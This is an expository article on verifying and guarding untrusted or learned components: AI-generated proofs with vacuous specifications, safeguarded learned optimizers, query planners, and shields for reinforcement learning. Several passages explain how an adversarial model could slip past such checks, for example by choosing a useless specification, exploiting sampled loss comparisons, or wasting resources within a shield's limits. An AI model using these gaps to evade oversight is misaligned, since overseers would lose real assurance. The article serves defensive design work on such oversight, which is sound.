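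Trying to prove a property can be useful even before the proof succeeds. According to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found and fixed hundreds of previously unnoticed bugs during the project, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. The report also describes a proof, with a more demanding specification, that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format conforms to the published standard.

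### Proving the wrong statement

A proof checker cannot check whether the statement it verifies is the one the user wanted. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result be zero or more, a program that always returns zero passes verification, even though the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

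They also reproduced an earlier system in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and ran it ten times on each of 164 short programming problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the results, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs included any formal condition on their output, and only 1.9% referred to a property defined in a separate specification. The earlier system had prompted the model to write tests rather than conditions, and Dafny assumes that such tests pass instead of proving it. For most programs, the verifier had therefore confirmed little more than that the code was well formed and would terminate.

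The proofs outside the 1.9% may still be useful. Vempaty and colleagues point out that a program can state a meaningful condition without referring to a separate specification, and that a reference to a specification can be meaningless if the specified property is true of everything. Their system requires such a reference in every program, yet 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 14.8% on another. If the tests and the verification software are correct, the specifications of the failing programs did not match what the problems required.

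A specification can also exclude cases that matter. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for code with proofs, describes an example in which a model wrote a condition on a program's input that required a number *k* to be smaller than the number of distinct items in a list, although the task also allows the two to be equal. A program proved correct under this condition would have no guarantee when they are equal.

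Some errors of this kind are easy to catch. One method that Vempaty and colleagues recommend is to write the condition on the output as a small program and run it on answers known to be wrong. If the program accepts any of them, the specification is too weak. In the example of the largest number, testing a wrong answer of zero would be enough to reveal the problem. The method can miss any requirement that the chosen answers don't test.

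The risk is greatest when the same model writes the program, the specification and the proof. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss how an Anthropic engineer had Claude formalize one of the company's software packages in Lean, which led to 16 sets of corrections. They welcome this as a way to find bugs but deny that it shows the code is correct, because a proof covers only its own formal model and specification. They work for a company that sells verification, but the argument does not depend on their experience. An adversary that replaced the language model could not get the kernel to accept a proof of a false statement, but if it also chose the specification, it could prove a true statement that was useless.

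The specification is therefore part of the trusted core, and someone other than the model has to supply it or read it. The library project had fuzz tests, and the zlib proof had a published standard. Many programs have neither, and the tasks people give AI agents in ordinary language rarely come with a formal definition of success. Rocq's kernel can check 180 million lines of proof without help, but a person still has to understand the specification, so it has to be short enough to read.

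## Learned optimizers and tests applied at each step

A proof checker checks a finished proof once. Numerical optimization takes thousands of small steps toward an unknown answer, so a trusted core cannot compare a proposal with that answer, but it can test whether each step makes progress.

An optimizer searches for the numbers *x* that make a function *f*(*x*), the loss, as small as possible. When engineers train a neural network, for example, *x* is the list of the network's weights. Gradient descent computes the gradient ∇*f*(*x*), which points in the direction of steepest increase, and moves the opposite way:

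new *x* = *x* − *s*∇*f*(*x*),

where *s* is the step size. A learned optimizer replaces this formula with a trained network. Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022), in *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*, trained a small network that keeps a memory of earlier steps, reads the gradient for each weight and proposes a change to that weight. The training runs lasted 100 steps, and in each the optimizer adjusted another small network that classified handwritten digits.

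Such an optimizer can diverge, meaning the loss grows instead of shrinking. One reason is that it is trained only on short runs, so training doesn't correct behavior that does harm at step 5,000. Another is that a step size suited to one function can be too large for a more steeply curved one. For *f*(*x*) = *cx*²/2, each gradient step with step size *s* multiplies *x* by 1 − *sc*. If *s* = 1.8 and *c* = 1, the factor is −0.8, and *x* shrinks by a fifth at every step. If *c* rises to 1.2, the factor is −1.16, and after 20 steps *x* is about 19 times as large as at the start.

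*Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization* (Ranjan, Park and Stellato, 2026) reports this kind of failure in an optimizer that learns only step sizes and similar settings. On logistic regression problems like those in the training data, settings trained for the lowest average loss solved more problems than settings designed for the worst case. After the researchers rescaled the data, which increased the curvature of the loss, allowing more steps no longer lowered the average loss. On another type of problem, the learned step sizes still solved many of the unfamiliar cases but appeared to diverge on a few.

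### Accepting a step only if its residual is small

*Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization* (Heaton, Chen and colleagues, 2020) pairs the learned optimizer with a fallback such as gradient descent and judges each proposed point by how far the fallback would move it. If one fallback step takes *x* to *F*(*x*), the length of that step, ‖*x* − *F*(*x*)‖, is the residual of *x*. The residual is zero exactly at a solution, so the core can measure progress without knowing where the solution is.

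Safe-L2O (for "learning to optimize") keeps a reference value, which starts at the residual of the first point. At each step, the learned component proposes a point *y* and the core computes its residual. If this residual is at most α times the reference value, for a fixed α below 1, the core moves to *y*. Otherwise it discards *y* and takes a fallback step from the current point. After either kind of step, the core lowers the reference value if the new point's residual is at most α times that value.

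Heaton and colleagues give five rules for lowering the reference value, the simplest of which multiplies it by a fixed number θ below 1. Suppose α and θ are both 0.9 and the reference value is 10. A proposal with a residual of 2 passes, and the reference value falls to 9. The next proposal can pass with a residual as high as 8.1, which would undo most of the progress. The method allows this because good learned optimizers sometimes get worse for a few steps before reaching a better final result. A threshold that followed the residual too closely would block those steps, but one that followed it too loosely could let the method oscillate and converge slowly.

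Heaton and colleagues prove that the distance from the current point to the set of solutions tends to zero, on four assumptions:

- The problem has a solution, and the fallback leaves a point where it is only if that point is a solution.
- The fallback is averaged, which means that its result is a weighted mean of the current point and the output of a map that never moves two points further apart. Gradient descent on a convex function qualifies if its step size is below 2/*L*, where *L* is the largest curvature.
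- The residual grows without limit as *x* moves off to infinity.
- If the core accepts infinitely many proposals, the reference value tends to zero. All five rules ensure this.

None of these assumptions is about the proposals. If the core accepts only finitely many proposals, it runs the fallback alone after the last one, and a classical theorem shows that repeating the fallback's averaged steps converges to a solution. If it accepts infinitely many, the residuals of the accepted points tend to zero along with the reference value. The third assumption keeps those points in a bounded region, where a residual close to zero means a solution is close. The fallback steps in between never increase the distance to a solution, so the whole sequence approaches the set of solutions.

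An adversary can still delay progress. With α and θ at 0.9, a proposal whose residual is above a millionth of the first residual can no longer pass after about 130 acceptances. The adversary can therefore set back the fallback's progress about 130 times, and the theorem does not limit the total number of steps. Ordinary learned optimizers need far less correction. In one test on data unlike the training data, the core intervened only at steps 2, 7 and 12.

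### Taking whichever step has the lower loss

Vítků and colleagues proposed a simpler test, which they call loss-guarded L2O. From the current point, the core computes both the learned proposal *y* and the gradient step *z*. It moves to *y* if *f*(*y*) < *f*(*z*) and to *z* otherwise. Safe-L2O has to compute an extra gradient at every proposal to test it, while loss-guarded L2O needs only the two losses. Neither method incurs a switching cost when it uses the fallback, because gradient descent can start from any point.

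The convergence proof assumes that the curvature of the loss is never above *L* and never below some positive number μ. Let *E* be the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss. A gradient step of size 1/*L* lowers the loss by at least ‖∇*f*‖²/(2*L*), and the lower limit on curvature makes ‖∇*f*‖² at least 2μ*E*. Together these give

*E* after the step ≤ (1 − μ/*L*) · *E* before the step.

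The core never moves to a point with a higher loss than the gradient step would reach, so the inequality holds whatever the learned component proposes. If *L* is 100 times μ, the gap shrinks by at least 1% at each step and falls to a millionth of its starting value within 1,375 steps. (The published formula misplaces μ, which also leads the paper to impose an unnecessary limit on the step size.)

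The test compares two steps from the same point, not two whole runs. A learned step may lower the loss more now but lead to a point from which later gradient steps make slower progress. A guarded run can therefore fall behind plain gradient descent, although it cannot converge more slowly than the proved rate.

Engineers usually estimate the gradient from small random samples of the data, called mini-batches. For this case, the theorem also assumes that the estimates are right on average and have bounded variance, and that the step size shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps. Under these assumptions, it proves convergence in expectation. Neural network losses are not convex, so the proof does not cover the networks on which Vítků and colleagues tested their method.

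In those 2022 experiments, the learned optimizer made fast progress for about 1,000 steps on the task it had trained on, then began to diverge. The guarded version switched to gradient descent and kept improving. On convolutional networks, a type designed for images, the learned optimizer diverged quickly, and the guarded version did about as well as gradient descent alone. Safe-L2O diverged there too, and a search over its settings found none that worked. On one data set where gradient descent got stuck, the guarded version was performing much better after 50,000 steps than either the learned optimizer or gradient descent alone.

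### When the check is noisy

Comparing losses exactly would require two passes through the whole training set for every decision. Vítků and colleagues instead let each optimizer take ten steps and compared the results on ten new mini-batches (1,280 examples in total). On a simple dataset of two-dimensional points, the guarded run began to diverge after about 20,000 steps.

They suspected that the guard was choosing the diverging learned optimizer too often, because the loss was by then so low that the candidates probably differed by less than the chance variation between groups of ten mini-batches. In an appendix added after publication, they reported that the instability disappeared when they raised both the number of mini-batches per comparison and the number of steps between comparisons from ten to 2,000. This supports their explanation, but the extra steps also gave any real difference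 between the optimizers more time to build up.

A calculation shows how quickly such a check loses its value. Suppose the difference between the candidates' losses varies from one mini-batch to the next with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the core picks the worse candidate this often:

| True difference in loss | With 10 mini-batches | With 2,000 mini-batches |
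|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08% | Almost never |
| 0.001 | 38% | 0.0004% |
| 0.0001 | 49% | 33% |

As a run approaches the minimum, the candidates' losses draw closer together, and a check on a fixed number of examples becomes little better than chance. To keep the error rate constant, the sample has to grow a hundredfold whenever the difference shrinks tenfold. Vítků and colleagues suggest enlarging the sample when the two loss estimates start to overlap. The core could also take the fallback step unless the learned step is better by more than the noise, so that most errors would be unnecessary fallback steps.

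Sampling can fail against an adversarial proposer even far from the minimum. Suppose that, on a training set of 60,000 examples, the proposed weights do slightly better than the gradient step on every example except one, where the loss is enormous. A random sample of 1,280 examples misses that one 98% of the time, in which case the core accepts the proposal. The proof holds for every proposer only if the core compares exact losses.

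The fallback also needs checking. In some early runs, Vítků and colleagues used too large a step size for the fallback, gradient descent, and the loss exploded when the core switched to it.

### Learned help for a classical method

A study from November 2026 gives the learned component a smaller role. Kimiaei and Babaie-Kafaki (2026), in *Safeguarded Learning-Assisted Nonlinear Conjugate Gradient Methods*, start from classical methods that choose each direction of travel by combining the gradient *g* with the previous direction:

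new direction = −*g* + β · previous direction.

A standard formula normally supplies the number β. A small network that learns during the run may propose β when the formula breaks down or progress stalls. A second network may propose a starting step length after the usual search for one fails.

The core can correct a bad β instead of rejecting it. It computes the range of values for which the direction still leads downhill and is not too long compared with the gradient, and moves any value outside this range to the nearest end. It then accepts a step only if the loss falls enough. Each accepted step lowers the loss by at least a constant times ‖*g*‖². If the loss has a lower bound and the gradient does not change too abruptly, the total decrease is finite, so the gradient must tend to zero. The argument does not depend on the source of β or require a convex loss. However, a gradient of zero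 may mark a saddle point or a poor local minimum.

The constant in this proof can be extremely small. With the study's own settings, a largest curvature of 1 and a starting loss one unit above its lower limit, the proof guarantees only that the gradient will fall to one millionth within about 2 × 10⁵⁷ steps. This bound rules out endless failure but is too large to help in planning a computation.

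Kimiaei and Babaie-Kafaki compared six classical methods with their assisted versions on 480 test problems. Every assisted version solved more problems than its classical counterpart, by 9 to 30. The largest gain was from 384 to 414. However, each classical version solved one to nine problems that its assisted version did not. When both versions solved a problem, they usually needed the same number of function and gradient evaluations, and the classical version was usually faster.

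The extra solutions may not be due to the learned part, because the assisted versions also had additional safeguards and recovery rules, and the study does not report how often the networks intervened. In a separate test on a physics problem, the assisted version cut the number of evaluations from 1,491 to 543, but a fixed recovery rule produced that reduction. The experiments also enabled an emergency branch, which can accept a step even if it raises the loss. The proof excludes this branch, and the study does not report how often it ran.

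### Guarantees from sample problems

Worst-case theorems give little information about what an optimizer achieves in a fixed number of steps. If *L* is 100 times μ, the proof for loss-guarded L2O guarantees only that the gap after 100 steps is at most 37% of its starting value. The designers of a robot that has time for 100 steps want to know how often it will have a good enough answer by then.

Sambharya and Stellato (2024), in *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers*, estimate this from sample problems, which they assume are independent draws from a single distribution. They run the optimizer for a fixed number of steps on *N* problems and count the answers that miss a chosen tolerance. Let *q* be the observed failure rate and *p* the true one. If nobody used those problems to design the optimizer, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

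*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) ≤ ln(2/δ)/*N*.

With 1,000 problems, no failures and δ = 1%, the true failure rate is at most 0.53%. The same formula works for a learned optimizer if its designers freeze it after training and test it on held-out problems.

PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds can use the training problems themselves. Sambharya and Stellato draw the optimizer's weights at random from a learned distribution and bound the average failure rate over these draws. The right-hand side of the formula becomes (KL + ln(*N*/δ))/*N*, where KL measures how far training has moved the distribution from one chosen beforehand. If KL is 50 in the same example, the bound rises from 0.53% to 6.0%.

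Neither bound can reach zero, even if the optimizer succeeds on every sample problem. Ranjan and colleagues stress that PAC-Bayes and held-out bounds apply only to the distribution that produced the training problems. Conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from held-out cases, depends on a similar assumption. These bounds also cover only the optimizer under test. If an adversary replaced it, they would no longer apply, but the theorems about safeguards would still hold. Engineers can get both kinds of guarantee by adding a safeguard and then testing the guarded system on held-out problems.

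During training, Ranjan and colleagues choose step sizes for the worst distribution within a set earth mover's distance of the training data. A distance of zero gives ordinary training, a very large one gives a worst-case design, and values in between give a compromise, so the distance acts like a trust parameter. On the rescaled logistic regression problems, the resulting step sizes solved every case to within a relative tolerance of one in a thousand.

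With high probability, their bound covers every distribution within a sufficiently large distance, but that distance hardly shrinks with more data. For an optimizer that takes ten steps, doubling the number of training problems reduces the distance's main term by less than 1%. In their experiments, they chose the distance by cross-validation instead, so the proved bound does not automatically apply to the settings they tested.

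### Learned query planners

Databases contain another kind of optimizer, the query planner, which decides how to carry out a query, including the order in which to combine tables and the method for each step. Every valid plan returns the same answer, so a bad choice only wastes time, though it can waste a lot.

In *RELOAD*, Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026) compared Balsa, a learned planner that builds whole plans, with the standard planner of the PostgreSQL database. Balsa failed to beat the standard planner on 15 of 26 test queries. Lee and colleagues point out that most studies report the total time for a set of queries, which can hide severe slowdowns on individual ones. They designed their own system, RELOAD, to reduce these slowdowns. On their measure of such slowdowns, it scored up to 2.4 times better than earlier systems. This experimental result does not guarantee a limit on how slow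 any particular query may become.

Bao, an earlier system, restricts the learned component to choosing a set of hints, which switch particular methods on or off. The standard planner then builds the plan. *Low Rank Learning for Offline Query Optimization* (Yi, Tian and colleagues, 2025) states that plans made this way are much more likely to be reasonable. But the restriction alone does not bound the regret. If the component switches off index lookups for a query that needs one row out of a billion, the planner may have to scan the whole table.

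Yi and colleagues built LimeQO for workloads that repeat the same queries, such as those behind live dashboards. While the database is idle, a model predicts which untested query plans will be fast, and LimeQO tests the most promising ones. It stops each test once the plan has taken longer than the fastest one known for that query. When a user sends the query, the database uses the fastest plan found so far, which may be the default. A new query always runs with the default plan first.

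LimeQO's predictions decide only which plans to test. An adversary that controlled them could waste idle time but could not put an untested plan into use. The wasted time is also limited, because testing all 48 alternatives for each query takes at most 48 times as long as running the workload with its default plans, or six days for a three-hour workload. With its ordinary predictions, LimeQO halved the running time of a three-hour workload after an hour and a half of tests.

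Yi and colleagues state that no query will become slower, "absent data shift". This requires test times to match later running times. Measured times vary, so choosing the fastest of dozens of measurements favors plans that happened to do well in the test. The comparison of noisy losses has the same weakness. Yi and colleagues used the median of five runs in their experiments.

A tested plan can also become slow as tables grow. A method that compares every row of one table with every row of another makes 10,000 comparisons when each table has 100 rows, but 100 million when each has 10,000. Yi and colleagues report that the best hints typically stay the same when the data shift, but this is not guaranteed. For queries that only read data, a timer like the one in Sha's sorting system would guarantee a limit on the slowdown by switching to the default plan when time runs out.

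## Shields and backup controllers

A safeguarded optimizer can compute a bad point, reject it and stay where it was. A controller that opens a valve or steers a car may be unable to undo an action, so the trusted core has to work out each action's possible consequences before the action takes effect. A shield is a verifier that does this and blocks or replaces unsafe actions.

The controllers usually come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Training itself can be dangerous, because the program may have to try a harmful action before it learns to avoid it.

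### Safe states

A safety property states that some event never happens, such as a tank overflowing. Enforcing it requires blocking both the actions that cause the event immediately and earlier actions that make it unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge because past a certain point it can no longer stop in time.

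The safe set *W* leaves out such lost states. Let Post(*s*, *a*) be the set of all states that the environment can bring about when the controller takes action *a* in state *s*. Then *W* is the largest set of states such that

- the forbidden event has not happened in any state in *W*, and
- every state *s* in *W* has at least one action *a* for which Post(*s*, *a*) lies entirely inside *W*.

In each state, the shield permits exactly the actions for which Post(*s*, *a*) lies inside *W*.

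Designers compute *W* by treating the problem as a game in which the controller picks an action and its opponent, the environment, picks the outcome from Post(*s*, *a*). They first mark every state in which the forbidden event has happened. They then mark each state in which, whatever action the controller picks, the environment can move to a marked state, and they repeat this step until it adds no new states. The unmarked states form *W*. The amount of computation grows linearly with the size of the game, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

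### A water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues apply the method to a 100-liter hot-water tank. Users draw off up to 1 liter a second. A valve lets in between 1 and 2 liters a second when open and nothing when closed. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The tank must never run dry or overflow. A learned component operates the valve and tries to save heating energy, which depends on the water level in a way the designers do not know.

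In whole liters, the level has to stay between 1 and 99. A state consists of the level, the position of the valve and the number of seconds for which the valve still has to hold that position. The backward computation needs two rounds:

- Round 1 marks the states at 98 or 99 liters in which the valve has to stay open for at least one more second, because that second could add 2 liters. It also marks the states at 1 liter in which the valve has to stay closed.
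- Round 2 marks the states at 96 or 97 liters in which the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, and those at 2 liters in which it has to stay closed for two more seconds.

A third round adds nothing, because whenever the valve is free to move, at least one of its positions is safe. The shield then permits the following:

| Valve, when free to move | Level in liters | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
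| Closed | 1 | Open |
| Closed | 2 to 93 | Open or stay closed |
| Closed | 94 to 99 | Stay closed |
| Open | 1 to 3 | Stay open |
| Open | 4 to 97 | Close or stay open |
| Open | 98 or 99 | Close |

If the valve opened at 94 liters, three seconds of full inflow could bring the level to 100. A check that covered only the next second would let the valve open at 97 liters, since the level could reach at most 99 in that time. The valve would then have to stay open, and the tank could overflow a second later. Alshiekh and colleagues report the same limits of 4 and 93. Their version of the game has 602 states, and their software computed a shield for it in less than a second.

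### What the theorem assumes

If the system starts in *W*, the shield can always permit at least one action, and every action it permits keeps the system in *W*. The forbidden event therefore never happens, whatever policy the learned component follows, even one an adversary designed to cause it.

The theorem holds for any learned component, but only if a safe action always exists. If users could draw 3 liters a second from the tank, they could empty it even with the valve open. *W* would then contain no states, and no shield could guarantee safety. Every action also has to pass through the shield, which security engineers call complete mediation, and the shield has to have access to the current state.

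The model must also include everything the environment can do. If the real inflow could reach 3 liters a second, opening the valve at 93 liters might flood the tank. Alshiekh and colleagues' construction counts behavior that the model excludes as a win for the controller, so the shield permits every action once it observes such behavior. A designer who expects the model to be wrong at times therefore needs a separate emergency procedure. Könighofer and colleagues add that a shield cannot correct a vision system that misidentifies an object.

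Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, that action could lead to a violation that no later choice could rule out.

### A verified backup in place of a game

The Simplex architecture combines an unverified controller, a verified backup and a decision module, and it avoids solving a game over all states. The backup's recoverable region is the set of states from which it is certain to keep the system safe. The decision module switches to the backup when the unverified controller proposes an action that could take the system out of this region within one time step.

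*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the switching rule with a rover whose backup begins by braking as hard as it can. At speed *v*, with maximum deceleration *a*, the rover's stopping distance is *v*²/(2*a*). Its top speed is 0.8 meters per second and its maximum deceleration is 1.6 meters per second squared, so it can always stop within 0.2 meters. It must also keep a clearance of 0.2 meters, plus a centimeter for obstacles that stick out between its sensors. At top speed, a state is therefore recoverable only if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 meters away.

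Suppose an obstacle is 0.45 meters ahead and the learned controller proposes to continue at top speed. By the next decision, a tenth of a second later, the gap would be 0.37 meters. The decision module rejects the proposal and the backup controller brakes, stopping the rover 0.25 meters from the obstacle.

If both designs use the same model, the recoverable region lies inside the safe set *W*, because *W* contains every state from which some controller could avoid the event, and the recoverable region contains only those from which this particular backup can. As a result, a rover may brake for an obstacle it could have swerved around. In return, the designers have to verify only one simple controller.

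In the original Simplex design, the unverified controller stayed off after a switch to the backup until someone turned it back on. Neural Simplex returns control to it automatically. The rover's learned controller takes over again once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 meters away, which is far enough to rule out another switch for the next four steps.

While the backup is in control, Neural Simplex also retrains the learned controller. It simulates what the controller would have done and penalizes proposals that would have left the recoverable region. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 rover runs. Phan and colleagues then tested the learned controller without the backup from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 runs and reached its target in 865. After retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs and reached its target in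 970. The safety guarantee does not depend on this improvement, because the decision module still checks every action.

Their other example is an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can lower blood glucose to a dangerous level, and the device cannot take back a dose. The backup can only turn off the pump, so the decision module has to switch to the backup while turning off the pump can still prevent dangerously low glucose. The module checks this by simulating a model of the patient. A deliberately undertrained controller reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs, but in none after 61 retraining updates.

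### Restricting choices or correcting them

A pre-shield gives the learned component a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the component choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. Both give the same safety guarantee, as long as the core refuses any action not on the pre-shield's list.

Pre-shields and post-shields affect learning differently. A pre-shield requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of permitted actions. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that has finished training. But it can mislead a component that is still learning, because when the shield replaces an action, the reward that follows belongs to an action the component did not choose. Alshiekh and colleagues let the component rank several actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. In one of their grid worlds, the component found the best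 route only when it ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe ones.

In most of the experiments, shielding also made learning faster. A simulated car learning to drive around a block learned sooner with a shield and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield prevented violations but did not change the score.

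*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) compared shields that were active during training (pre-shields) with shields added afterward (post-shields). One task was to follow another car closely without hitting it. The controller trained with the shield had a 39% lower cost than the one that received it later, because the late shield often overrode the strategy the controller had learned. Choosing the replacement actions to minimize cost recovered only about 5%. Penalizing unsafe behavior without a shield made violations rarer but did not rule them out.

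A learned component can come to depend on its shield. Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a pendulum, using a shield in two different ways. In the first, the shield replaced each unsafe action and the controller learned only from the replacement. After training, this controller proposed an unsafe action in every one of 1,000 test runs. In the second, the shield penalized each unsafe proposal and safely ended the run, and the trained controller proposed no unsafe actions.

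Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tested the effect of removing the shield after early training. Averaged over six tasks, the agent violated the safety property in 502 of 5,000 episodes after learning if the shield was removed suddenly, and in 5 if it was withdrawn gradually. An agent that never had a shield did so in 1,023 episodes, and one that kept its shield did so in none.

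### Safety without progress

Shields can guarantee that nothing forbidden happens, but in general they cannot guarantee that the task gets done. For example, a rover can avoid all collisions by never moving.

"The rover eventually reaches its target" is a liveness property, which no finite record of events can violate, because the rover might still arrive later. A shield therefore has no clear moment to intervene. If it intervenes early, it may interrupt a component that would have succeeded. The shield can still block actions that would make the target unreachable, such as letting the battery run down far from a charging station.

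Carr and colleagues prove that a policy with this kind of shield reaches the goal with probability 1 if it is fair, meaning that it takes every permitted action infinitely often in any state it visits infinitely often. Fairness is an assumption about the learned component, and an adversarial component could violate it by driving back and forth forever. Even for a fair policy, the theorem doesn't limit the number of steps this takes. In one of their tasks, a robot has to reach a door while avoiding a faster robot. A shielded policy that chose among the permitted actions at random reached the door within 100 steps in only 8% of runs.

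With a deadline, completing the task becomes a safety property, because a shield can forbid missing the deadline. *W* then contains only states from which some trusted strategy can still finish on time, and the shield switches to that strategy when time runs short. The processor that speeds up to complete its job works this way. The method requires a trusted strategy that can do the whole task, and designers often use a learned component because they don't have such a strategy.

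### Accepting some risk

The game against the environment gives rare events the same weight as common ones. If the brakes might fail, the opponent makes them fail, and there may be no safe action left. A probabilistic shield uses a model that assigns a probability to each outcome, and permits an action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk over the next *h* steps as

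risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · *p*(*s′*, *h* − 1),

where the sum runs over all possible next states *s′*, P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability of reaching *s′*, and *p*(*s′*, *h* − 1) is the lowest probability of the forbidden event that any policy could achieve in the remaining steps. If every action exceeds δ, the shield permits those with the lowest risk.

The threshold does not limit the risk of a whole run. The formula assumes that the controller behaves as safely as possible after the current action, which a learned component may not do. Suppose that at each junction a delivery robot can take a shortcut, with a 5% chance of a crash, or a detour, with none. If δ is 10%, the shield permits every shortcut, because the total risk from that point would be only 5% if the robot took detours afterwards. A robot that takes 20 shortcuts crashes with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.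 Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* that a series of bad choices can make a violation very likely.

A shield could instead keep a risk budget for the whole run. It would permit two shortcuts, with a combined risk of 9.75%, and require detours after that. Könighofer and colleagues object that such shields are often too cautious and hard to compute, and that they count earlier risks against the controller even when nothing went wrong. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a shield that permits exactly the policies that meet the chosen probability threshold. The proof holds even if the designers know only a set that contains the true transition probabilities.

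Most probabilistic shields look only a limited number of steps ahead, since even a tiny risk per step becomes a near certainty over a long enough run. Jansen and colleagues tested a shield that looked ten steps ahead in PAC-MAN, a game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. In a large maze with four ghosts, the player won no games with or without the shield, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player. The shield also had no absolute limit on risk. It compared each action with the safest one available, so it always permitted at least one action, even when every action was dangerous.

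### Uncertain states and learned dynamics

If the shield cannot observe the exact state, it can keep a list of all the states the system might be in. Suppose the list for a robot in a dark corridor contains cell 3 and cell 4, and a stairwell lies just beyond cell 4. Moving forward is safe from cell 3 but not from cell 4, so the shield blocks the move.

Carr and colleagues prove that this shield needs no probabilities. To avoid a forbidden event, it needs a model that includes every transition that can occur, and any extra transitions only make the shield more cautious. A shield that must also exclude dead ends needs the exact set of transitions, because a route that exists only in the model could make a dead end look like a way to the goal. Across the six tasks, an unshielded agent violated the safety property in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, and the shielded agent never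 did.

Even when designers have a model, working out exactly which states can follow from each action may be too hard. Brorholt and colleagues instead divide the state space into small regions, simulate the model from a few points in each region, and record which regions it reaches. This took 19 minutes in their example of a player who has to keep a ball bouncing, while a rigorous computation on the same grid took 41 hours. The samples can miss a transition, so the shield is not provably safe. On a coarser grid, a shield built with two sample points per dimension allowed an unsafe run in testing, while one built with four allowed none in a million runs with random actions. These tests are weak evidence of safety against an adversary, who could steer toward a transition that the samples missed.

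When the dynamics are unknown, designers can learn a model from data. Reed and Lahijanian (2024) do this in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* and prove a bound that accounts for errors in the learned model. They assume that random disturbances have a fixed maximum size and that the unknown dynamics are smooth, with a known limit on how irregular they can be. Their model gives a range for each transition probability. An algorithm then removes actions until every remaining policy has less than a 5% chance of violating the property from any state the algorithm can verify. The bound covers whole policies, so it avoids the problem of repeated shortcuts.

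Reed and Lahijanian tested the method on simulated satellites that chose actions at random for ten orbits. All 1,000 failed without the shield, usually from loss of power, and all 1,000 survived with it. The shield was designed to keep a satellite safe only for the next two one-minute steps, and the algorithm could guarantee this from only 59.6% of the model's states. When they required safety for all time, the algorithm found no safe actions. The proof therefore covers two minutes at a time, and survival for ten orbits is an experimental result.

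*RECREG* (2026) also deals with unknown dynamics. In one mode, it estimates the risk of actions directly, without a model. It proves that these estimates converge, but convergence by itself does not limit the number of violations during learning.

In all these methods, the trusted core contains something estimated from samples. The guarantee still holds if an adversary chooses the policy, but it fails if the samples are misleading or the assumptions about them are wrong.

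### Current practice

Könighofer and colleagues identify scale as a central limitation in their November 2025 review in *Communications of the ACM*. Current methods can handle models with up to billions of states, but practical systems may need many more. Designers can shrink a model by leaving out whatever does not affect safety. One PAC-MAN maze has about 10⁵⁰ states, but only about 10¹² when the model leaves out which dots the player has eaten. Even then, Jansen and colleagues had to split the computation into many smaller parts. According to the review, researchers first tried shields on computer games and have only recently applied them to robots and self-driving cars.

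Pranger and Könighofer wrote in June 2026 that few reinforcement-learning researchers use shields, partly because the software is awkward. They knew of only one tool, Tempest, that computes shields for probabilistic environments, and its users had to connect its output to their own programs by hand. Their new library, Tempestpy, makes that connection in a few lines of Python. It computes the risk of every action before training starts and looks the values up during the run.

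The user still has to supply a formal model of the environment, a safety property, a risk threshold and a function that translates the program's observations into model states. All four belong to the trusted core. An error in the translation function, for example, would make the shield check the wrong state.

Pranger and Könighofer also provide a set of grid worlds that generate their own models. In one, an agent crosses slippery ground beside lava. With a shield threshold of 1% or 0.1%, the agent fell in only a few times and earned high rewards early in training, while an unshielded agent fell in throughout training. These models match their environments by construction, so the tests do not show how a shield performs with an approximate model of a real machine. Tempestpy also has to list every state individually, which restricts it to small models.

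### Forbidden events and cost ratios

A competitive ratio lets the permitted loss grow with the optimal loss, whereas a shield with an absolute guarantee limits harm directly. The shielded tank never overflows, no matter how long it runs or how well another controller might have done.

The same shield does not limit other quantities, such as energy use. An adversary controlling the tank's valve could hold the water near whichever level takes the most energy to heat, and every action would pass the shield's check. Designers can add such a limit, as Agrawal and colleagues did when they combined a hard deadline with a cap on energy use, but they need a separate proof for it.

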